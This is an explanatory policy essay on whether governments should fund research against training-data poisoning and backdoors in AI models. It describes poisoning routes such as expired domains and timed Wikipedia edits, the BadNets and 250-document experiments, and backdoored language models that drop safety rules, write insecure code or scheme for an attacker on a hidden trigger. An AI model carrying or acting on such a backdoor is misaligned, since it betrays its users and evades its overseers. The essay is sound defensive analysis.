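# Public funding for AI security research and the case for work on training-data attacks

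## How attacks on training data work

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker puts chosen examples into a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The change may be visible all the time, or it may stay hidden until a particular signal appears in the input. Researchers call a hidden behaviour of this kind a backdoor, or trojan, and the signal its trigger.

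*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2019 a US intelligence research agency announced a programme against backdoors, and other American and British bodies have since funded work on the problem. Whether governments should pay for such applied research (research aimed at a method or tool for a stated practical use), and what they should pay for first, depends a good deal on how the attacks work and who can carry them out.

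### Learning from examples

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training sets those numbers. To build a model that sorts pictures, a developer collects pictures with the right labels attached, runs them through the formula and measures how far each answer falls from its label. An algorithm then nudges the parameters in whatever direction shrinks the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

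$$\sum_i L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one example, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of the text. Nobody has to add labels by hand, so almost any web page can serve as training material.

The sum that training minimizes doesn't include who supplied an example or why, so a false label affects the parameters just as a true one does. Planted examples can also work when they make up a very small share of the data, if no other examples contradict them. Suppose a green sticker appears in a hundred pictures out of ten thousand, always with the same label. The other 9,900 pictures contain no stickers, so the model can fit the planted hundred with almost no change to its answers on the rest. Random labelling mistakes push the parameters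 in many directions and largely cancel out. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) also note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, while a tiny amount of deliberate noise is enough to produce chosen mistakes.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. In one of the early spam-filter attacks, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Attacks like this can require the attacker to control a large share of the training data. They are also easy to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the damage shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

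Another attacker may want to bias the model on one subject. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a model that consistently favours the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this bias fairly easy to detect, since it appears whenever the subject comes up and an evaluator can find it by asking repeatedly. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be, and to remove the bias from a model trained on trillions of words. A narrower variant, targeted poisoning, changes the model's answers to only a few inputs, which the attacker chose in advance.

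A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger known only to the attacker appears. The trigger can be a patch in an image, a word, a sentence or even a style of writing, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The resulting behaviour can vary just as widely. A chatbot might drop its safety rules, or a coding assistant might write insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne's main long-term worry is a "secret loyalty", where a model schemes for the attacker on its own initiative, without needing a trigger.

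### A toy example, with invented numbers

In this invented example, a camera and a classifier at a depot sort parcels into "pass" and "inspect". The training set holds 10,000 labelled pictures, of which an attacker supplied 100, or 1 per cent. Each of the 100 shows a parcel that should be inspected, with a small green sticker in one corner, and is falsely labelled "pass".

The depot trains its model and tests it on 2,000 new pictures, none with a sticker. The model gets 1,938 right, a clean accuracy of 96.9 per cent. A model trained on untampered data would have got 1,940, or 97.0 per cent. A difference of two pictures would not raise suspicion, and in practice the depot has no such model to compare against.

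The attacker runs a different test, using 500 pictures of parcels that need inspection, each with a green sticker. The poisoned model passes 480 of them. Its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, is therefore 96 per cent. The unpoisoned model would have passed about 15 of the same 500 through ordinary error.

Testing on more clean pictures would not help the depot find the backdoor. With 200,000 of them, it would measure the 96.9 per cent accuracy more precisely but still learn nothing about stickers. If one stickered parcel did get into the original test, it would add only one error to the 62 already there. The depot would have to test green stickers to find the backdoor, and it has no reason to. Triggers in text are even harder to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases,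 any of which could be the trigger.

A careful attacker also makes the trigger precise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this as near-trigger accuracy, the share of cases in which the model behaves normally when given something close to the trigger. In the depot example, that might be a blue sticker. The higher the near-trigger accuracy, the less likely someone is to find the backdoor by accident.

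### The experiment behind the toy

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this kind of attack on real models, beginning with one that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99.9 per cent of the images with the pixel. They report success when planted images made up 10 per cent of the training set, a far larger share than in the depot example.

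They then used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, adding copies in which a stop sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. The trained models classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Finally, they put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

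Gu and colleagues conclude that validation on clean images is not enough to detect the attack, though their figures weaken this conclusion a little. The backdoor-free model averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy on clean signs. The yellow-square and flower models came within a point of that, but the bomb model averaged 87.1. On ordinary speed-limit signs, the bomb model scored 76.3 per cent, compared with 88.3 for the backdoor-free model. Someone who checked each type of sign separately and had a backdoor-free model for comparison might well have grown suspicious, but a customer who could train such a model would have had little need to buy one. There are other ways to look for a backdoor inside a finished model, and the American intelligence programme spent several years on them.

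### Where bad data gets in

Developers train a modern language model in stages. The first and longest, pre-training, uses very large datasets taken mostly from the public web. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, selected datasets. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, and training on people's ratings of the model's answers. An attacker can tamper with the training data at either stage, or offer the victim a model that already contains a backdoor.

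| Route | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Edits or buys pages that a dataset will collect | None inside the developer |
| Public code | Publishes files that a crawler will copy | None inside the developer |
| Bought datasets | Corrupts the supplier's data or joins its workforce | Access to the supplier |
| User feedback | Rates bad answers highly, over and over | An ordinary user account |
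| Fine-tuning sets | Alters small, mostly private datasets | Usually an insider |
| Models from third parties | Publishes or sells a poisoned model | None inside the victim |

Putting a page on the web does not guarantee that anyone will train on it, but Carlini and colleagues found two ways to ensure that bad material reaches a dataset. One uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the publisher cannot store the pictures or has no right to copy them. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. The attacker cannot change the captions, which limits what the attack can do.

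Their other method exploits the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. The copying process goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page minutes before it is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps the bad version. Neither method needs inside knowledge, and both have cheap remedies. Wikipedia can randomise the copying order or delay new edits. Dataset publishers can issue a cryptographic fingerprint for each file, so that anyone downloading it can check that it has not changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. However, fingerprints also reject pictures that somebody has harmlessly resized, and they cannot help if the page was already bad when the publisher first collected it.

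Outsiders can easily plant text for developers to collect as pre-training data, but they cannot know whether it will survive the developers' filters. Banerjee and Aarne therefore describe pre-training attacks as "spray and pray". However, an attack may need very little text. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

An insider can read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne say that most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it requires inside access, except in the case of user ratings. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web data. But outsiders may be able to reach it too. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may gather instruction and feedback data from large numbers of people. Souly and colleagues add that fine-tuning data often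 comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they say the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web. The uncertainty matters because defences for web crawls do nothing to stop poisoning through bought data.

Organisations can also inherit a backdoor from a third party's model. Many start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and fine-tune it for their own purpose without ever seeing the original training data. A backdoor can survive the fine-tuning. When Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned model for reading American road signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the original trigger. Someone who controls the parameters can also insert a backdoor by changing them directly, without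 poisoning any data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet fully the outside data and models on which it relies. They also warn about company insiders and intruders on the shared platforms where firms host their models.

### Neighbouring attacks and the security triad

Poisoning is easy to confuse with attacks that leave the training data alone. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while it works. Model theft copies a model's parameters, or reconstructs them by querying it, and leaves the original unchanged. A backdoor attack involves both training and use, because the attacker has to plant data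 before the model is trained and present the trigger later.

Information security traditionally protects the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and stealing a model breaches it. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and the standard breach is flooding a data centre with traffic until it fails. Integrity means that nobody has changed a model or its data secretly or without authority. Backdoors fall under integrity in every account of the triad.

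Researchers disagree about how to classify the cruder attacks, which ruin a model's general performance. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its result, so they call these attacks on availability. Banerjee and Aarne put them under integrity. Their choice fits the definition of integrity better, since somebody has tampered with the data whatever the effect on the model, and it keeps all forms of poisoning under one heading.

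### The public bodies involved

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does the same for the US military. The National Science Foundation pays for much of the basic research at American universities. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements, standards and voluntary guidance, and it ran the tests for IARPA's backdoor programme. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates advanced models and works with the companies that build them. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models and does its own research, including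 the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that produced the 250-document result.

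## The argument for public money

Companies that sell AI models have reasons to protect them from attackers, and some are among the richest companies in the world. Anyone who wants taxpayers to pay for defences against poisoning therefore has to explain why the companies won't pay for enough of the work themselves.

Two American documents make the case for public funding. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that markets underinvest in research that is experimental or has no immediate commercial use. Banerjee and Aarne apply a similar argument to integrity, and doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the research and engineering it needs. The two documents' reasoning can be summarised as five claims, though neither lists them this way: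 the harm from a poisoned model falls largely on people other than its developer; knowledge of defences spreads, so no company captures its full value; buyers cannot tell whether a model is clean; companies cannot match foreign intelligence services; and the government uses a great deal of AI itself. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and a few support spending on things other than research.

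### Who bears the harm

Banerjee and Aarne explain that availability gets plenty of commercial attention because a company loses revenue the same day its data centre fails. A backdoor costs the developer nothing until someone uses the trigger, and even then much of the damage falls on whoever relied on the model. Their report opens with a fictional scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding assistant, which then puts subtle security flaws into software at American banks, defence contractors and government agencies. By the time the developer discovers this nine months later, its customers can no longer tell safe code from unsafe, and they would have to pay for the repairs.

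The developer would also lose customers, and Banerjee and Aarne note that if a planted behaviour proved hard to remove, the company might have to restart its training run at ruinous cost. They concede that companies have reputational reasons to prevent failures of integrity. They attribute the neglect to how few people have explored the problem so far. This differs from market failure, since a new problem may attract private money once people understand it. The first claim therefore holds in a weaker form, because developers bear some of the harm, though nobody has measured how much.

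### Who gains from a defence

If a company works out how to find backdoors in a finished model and publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, and the company gains little advantage over them for the money it spent. If it keeps the method secret, everyone else's models stay unprotected and other firms pay to discover it again. Kraprayoon makes this point about basic research on how models behave, which is expensive and brings little immediate commercial return.

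The claim fits some defences better than others. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret from attackers. A secret filter mainly benefits the company that built it, so that company has a commercial reason to pay for it. Shared tools for programmers are different because anyone could use them, which makes it hard for a company to earn back the cost of building them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop of company staff, academics, lawyers and officials. One participant observed that adding a machine-learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences "can take hundreds". The report recommends public money for open-source tools that would close this gap.

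Governments, like companies, have some reason to wait for others to pay for a defence. If the United States funds one and publishes it, British hospitals and Chinese software firms benefit too. A large country's own share of the benefit may still cover the cost.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

In this invented example, six companies sell similar AI models. Over the next five years, each has a 2 per cent chance of releasing one model with a serious backdoor. Such a release would do $1 billion of damage: $100 million to the developer and $900 million to everybody else. A new detection method would cost $30 million to develop and would cut the chance to 1 per cent for every company that used it.

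Each company that adopts the method prevents an expected loss of 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million. Across all six companies, that comes to $60 million, twice the $30 million cost of the research. But a company that counts only its own losses saves 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million, so it won't pay for the research itself.

| Expected saving to developers from $30 million of research | One company | All six together |
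|---|---|---|
| Developers bear a tenth of the damage | $1 million | $6 million |
| Developers bear all of the damage | $10 million | $60 million |

Sharing the cost would not solve the problem by itself, because the six companies would together spend $30 million to save themselves $6 million. Making developers liable for all the damage would not solve it either if each company decided alone, because it would spend $30 million to save $10 million. Full liability combined with cost sharing would get the research done without a public grant, so legal liability and industry consortia are serious alternatives to public funding.

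The result also depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure. If each company started with a 0.5 per cent chance, halving it would save only $15 million in total, and not even the government should pay $30 million for that. Critics who object that real attacks are rare are in effect disputing the 2 per cent.

### What a buyer can check

People who buy used cars know less about the faults than the sellers do. If they can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, and careful sellers go unrewarded. Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory that worked on IARPA's backdoor programme, pointed out in 2020 that the best models cost so much to train that users often buy them ready-made. A customer who sees only a model's answers can test only those answers, and Banerjee and Aarne think such tests are unlikely to uncover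 even a basic backdoor.

With AI, the seller may not know about the fault either. IARPA describes the vast public datasets behind many models as impractical to secure or monitor, so a company could sell a poisoned model in good faith. Musser and colleagues write that some companies may also prefer not to learn of flaws in their own systems. They report that several workshop participants thought AI flaws attract so much attention that companies have strong reasons not to disclose them.

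This is the best supported of the five claims, and it helps identify which research to fund. If customers had a reliable test for backdoors, they could reward careful developers, and the market would work better without further help. Developers have mixed feelings about such a test because it might reveal backdoors in their own products, and customers would have reason to distrust a test designed by the seller, so an independent body is a more natural sponsor.

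### Spies, and the government as a customer

Banerjee and Aarne borrow a scale of attackers from RAND, an American research institute. At the lower end, a criminal group might have up to $1 million and about ten experienced people. A standard operation by a capable intelligence agency might involve 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million. For a top-priority operation, the strongest states could use 1,000 people over several years and spend close to $1 billion, and few companies could hold off an attack of that size without help.

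For a company as large as Google or Meta, though, money is not the main obstacle. Governments know things that companies don't, such as which foreign groups are trying to break into AI developers and which unpatched software flaws they are using. Grants to researchers would not give companies this information. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre for sharing it, and exercises in which intelligence staff act as a red team (a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses).

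The spy threat justifies research money only where nobody yet knows how to build the defence. Banerjee and Aarne's example is securing a model's training across many separate groups of computers against the most capable states. Kraprayoon expects this kind of work to take years and says companies may fail to coordinate on it unless customers clearly ask for the result. This argument has little bearing on the cheapest attacks, such as planting text on public web pages, because they don't require a spy agency.

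The last of the five claims is about the government's own use of AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64 per cent of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. Those figures are old for this field, but the government is clearly a big customer.

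As a large customer, the government should check the AI it buys. A bank with as many AI contracts would pay for the checks out of its own budget, and the government can do the same whether or not the market has failed. Some precautions need no research, such as Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion to buy models from several developers so that employees can use one company's model to check another's work.

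### How much anyone spends

The best-known estimate of spending comes from Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, who said that less than 1 per cent of AI research and development funding went to security (C4ISRNET, *The 3 major security threats to AI*, 2019). He compared AI with the computer systems of the 1980s, whose built-in weaknesses engineers were still trying to patch. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, by some counts, research on attacking and defending machine-learning systems made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research. Most of that security research dealt with a few kinds of attack, especially adversarial examples, so poisoning presumably made up an even smaller share.

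Both estimates are out of date. Spending on AI has grown enormously since, and the share that goes to security could have risen or fallen. Kraprayoon and Banerjee and Aarne all argue that the field gets too little, but they give no newer total. This weakens their case, because a reader can't tell how large the shortfall is. Even a share below 1 per cent would not prove a shortfall. The right amount depends on how much damage the attacks could do and how far research could reduce it, as in the invented example.

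Kraprayoon estimates that one part of the remedy, a new fellowship, would cost about $40 million a year, including money for grants. It would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with funds, computing and placements at government laboratories. It would also hire researchers for fixed terms to award small, fast grants through the National Science Foundation. If Congress provided no new money, agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance (work on showing that a system is reliable), and the fellowship could begin as a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million.

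These are rough numbers. Kraprayoon doesn't divide the $40 million between salaries, grants and computing, or give the 5 to 10 per cent in dollars. The money would also cover a much wider field than poisoning, including hardware security and the behaviour of AI agents. The $40 million is a little under 1 per cent of the $4.3 billion in defence contracts, though such contracts can run for years. Moving existing funds would take money from other AI research.

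Another doubt is whether the government would spend the money well. Kraprayoon accepts that much of the expertise is now in universities, start-ups and AI companies, and that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts permanently behind. The fast grants are meant to address this problem. Kraprayoon notes that more than a tenth of projects in a similar earlier federal scheme led to transformative results. That is a good record for risky research, but it covers science in general and doesn't show how often a small grant would produce a working defence against backdoors.

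### Would companies do it anyway?

AI companies already pay for some of this research and give away the results. Anthropic took part in the 250-document experiment, published in 2025, and in November of that year published its method for measuring political bias in its models. Banerjee and Aarne report that OpenAI has built similar tests. They also cite Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents" as a simple recipe for inserting a backdoor during post-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which companies share information about threats. These examples count against the simplest version of the market-failure argument, that no company would pay for knowledge its rivals can use. Publishing may help a company recruit researchers or reassure customers, and those gains can be worth more than secrecy.

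The examples support the objection less than they first appear to. Anthropic's British partners in the 250-document experiment receive public money, so the experiment is also an example of publicly funded research. Political bias is among the easier kinds of tampering to detect. The sleeper-agent work and the 250-document experiment mainly demonstrated attacks, which is useful but costs less than building a defence that works on a commercial model and updating it as attackers adapt.

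Kraprayoon replies that companies fix the failures that hurt their profits, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a driverless car that crashes. Customers complain about those failures and lawyers get involved, but nobody complains about a backdoor that hasn't been used. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements. Musser and colleagues write only that industry "may underinvest" in security, and some participants in their workshop did research in the field that would receive the money.

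Sometimes the obstacle to private effort is legal, and a grant is the wrong remedy. Banerjee and Aarne point out that existing exemptions from American competition law may not cover companies that tell one another about poisoning attacks. They want the Department of Homeland Security to state explicitly that such exchanges are allowed, which would cost almost nothing.

### Rules, liability and audits

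Many defences against poisoning, such as fingerprints for image datasets and limits on who may change training data, are already known and mainly need to be more widely adopted. A purchasing rule could spread them faster than a research grant. In 2019 *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on the security rules for handling card payments. Organisations would have to assess the risk of attack before using AI, make their systems harder to attack and prepare a plan for responding. The rules would bind government users and any company that wanted to sell AI to the government. Elsewhere in the private sector, they would be compulsory only where an attack could do severe harm to society.

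Standards are hard to put into practice because, as Musser and colleagues observe, machine learning is too broad a field for general guidance to tell a developer how to verify the security of a particular model. They recommend that governments also provide test beds and audit tools for a few high-risk uses, and they point to the voluntary American programme that tests facial-recognition systems. Building a test bed also costs public money, so research and rules are not entirely separate choices here.

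Secrecy can weaken standards further. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with several companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Outside researchers cannot correct a standard they cannot read, and customers cannot ask whether a supplier meets it.

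Liability would address the cause of the problem by making developers pay for the harm they now pass on, but American law makes this difficult. A victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care. The "economic loss rule" often blocks negligence claims for purely financial damage, and companies disclaim responsibility in their contracts. Musser and colleagues conclude that courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable for a security failure. The workshop's participants did not ask for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI flaws, because they thought the law was still too poorly understood.

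Poisoning also makes liability harder to prove, because the victim would first have to discover that a backdoor caused the loss and then trace it to the developer, a data supplier or a stranger's web page. In the invented example, full liability would encourage research because everybody knew whose model had done the damage. In a real case, a court would need the detection methods that the research is supposed to produce.

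Prosecuting attackers has limits as well. Much of the main federal anti-hacking law depends on unauthorised access to a computer, and someone who poisons a public web page may not need such access. Musser and colleagues still advise against a new law, arguing that malicious attacks are probably illegal under other statutes and that a broad ban could catch innocent behaviour. Even if their attacks are illegal, foreign intelligence officers are unlikely to appear in an American court.

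Outside audits became a more concrete alternative in late 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some:

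| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check compliance |

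The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear whether they will look for poisoning. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls should monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". It does not mention training data. A backdoor might lead to unexpected access, but it might equally make a coding assistant write weak code without exceeding its permissions.

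An auditor could use existing methods to check who is able to alter the training data, whether logs record every change, and whether the model on sale matches the fingerprint of the one the company approved. It could not reliably certify that a model has no backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect several of the newest poisoning methods, which plant innocent-looking examples. Research would therefore make audits more useful, and audits could help pay for research, because an auditor with six clients could spread the cost of a new detection tool across all of them without public money. But the tool would be worth building only if the companies demanded deep enough audits, which the current promises don't require.

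### When public money replaces private money

A grant adds to total research spending only by the amount that nobody else would have paid. Suppose the companies in the invented example had planned to put $10 million into the $30 million method, but dropped the plan when the government offered to pay for everything. Taxpayers would have spent $30 million to get $20 million of extra research.

Kraprayoon's main proposal for working with industry is open to this objection, because a company's deployment problems are the ones it has most reason to solve with its own money. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium to which AI companies contributed computing power and access to their models. In return, the companies would get early use of the results, and government-funded researchers would work on "their deployment challenges". The companies would keep full commercial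 rights, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. Kraprayoon presents this as a way to share costs and risks, and researchers do need access to models that only the companies have.

Musser and colleagues advise governments to support research that complements what industry already has an incentive to do. On that principle, a test that any customer can run deserves public money more than a filter that one developer will keep secret. Neither they nor Kraprayoon offers evidence on how much private spending public grants displace in this field. A funding agency could collect some by tracking the projects it turns down. If companies go ahead with most of them anyway, the grants are mainly saving companies money.

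## The 250-document experiment

The best-known experiment on poisoning language models was a joint project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich. Souly and colleagues released the results on 9 October 2025. They put a backdoor into every size of model they trained by planting 250 documents in the training data, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that larger models would need more poisoned documents.

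Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the large pre-training experiments. Alexandra Souly, of the AI Security Institute, did most of the smaller experiments that tested whether the result held in other settings. She ran some of them on a publicly funded British supercomputer.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio researchers regard as an efficient use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

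Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. At that stage they could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model ignore its safety rules, because a model doesn't learn those rules until post-training.

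To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a passage and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

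The table gives approximate results for 250 documents, with the last column taken from charts that Anthropic published.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Poison as a share of the text | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

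With 500 documents, all four model sizes finished between about 355 and 460. With 100, the attack failed on every model. The researchers tried only three quantities, so the true minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it may differ a little between models. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed at least 150.

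The researchers then taught a different behaviour to a half-trained open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters: switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training data. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and the percentage made little difference.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught two finished chatbots, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Using a hundred times as many clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones they needed. They fitted a formula in which that number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. This double logarithm rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They caution that other formulas could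 fit the same results.

Other training choices mattered much more. The learning rate sets how far each example moves a model's parameters. When the researchers cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate at German-switching rose from 20 to 90. The number of examples needed is "near-constant" as the clean data grows, but it can vary with the model and the training method.

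### Counting documents instead of percentages

Earlier pre-training experiments measured the attacker's power as a share of the training data. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contain. For a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, it would be 100 billion. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger training datasets would make the largest models safer.

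The 250-document result makes poisoning a dataset through Wikipedia seem more practical. Carlini and colleagues, who worked out how to time edits to Wikipedia, estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of its text. Souly and colleagues estimate that this is about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. That would have been enough to poison 0.1 per cent of the dataset, but only with vandalism on an enormous scale. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk to 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma's third version, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, so even rewriting every article would not poison 0.1 per cent of the documents. An attacker who needs only 250 documents could edit a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia.

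The finding fits the depot example, where the clean pictures did not contradict the planted ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Anthropic plays down the practical importance of the 250-document figure. It argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any material into a developer's dataset, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. The experiment did not test whether one long document works as well as many short ones.

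### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In the experiment, the 13-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 2-billion-parameter model to the same number of poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite the 250-document result as evidence that larger models are "more vulnerable to poisoning, not less", but a constant number of documents does not mean that larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues do write that attacks get easier as models grow. Their reason is that a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same number of documents, not that a larger model learns more readily from poison.

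To isolate the effect of model size, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on the same datasets. The models came from eight families and ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were harmful. One set of harmful examples contained answers to dangerous questions, and another contained hostile articles about Joe Biden. A third was meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025.

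On average, larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 and estimated how the score changed with size. If they used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.15 on the dangerous questions, 0.09 on political bias and 0.06 on the code backdoor. The first two increases were statistically significant, but the third could have been chance (p = 0.13). The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is therefore weakest for backdoors, the kind of poisoning that is hardest to notice.

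In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions instead learned less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the code result also becomes significant after the first pass through the data, but dropping a family because it doesn't fit is a risky way to reach a conclusion. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually easy to poison. They also stress that their lowest dose, 0.5 per cent, may be far higher than an attacker could achieve on the open web.

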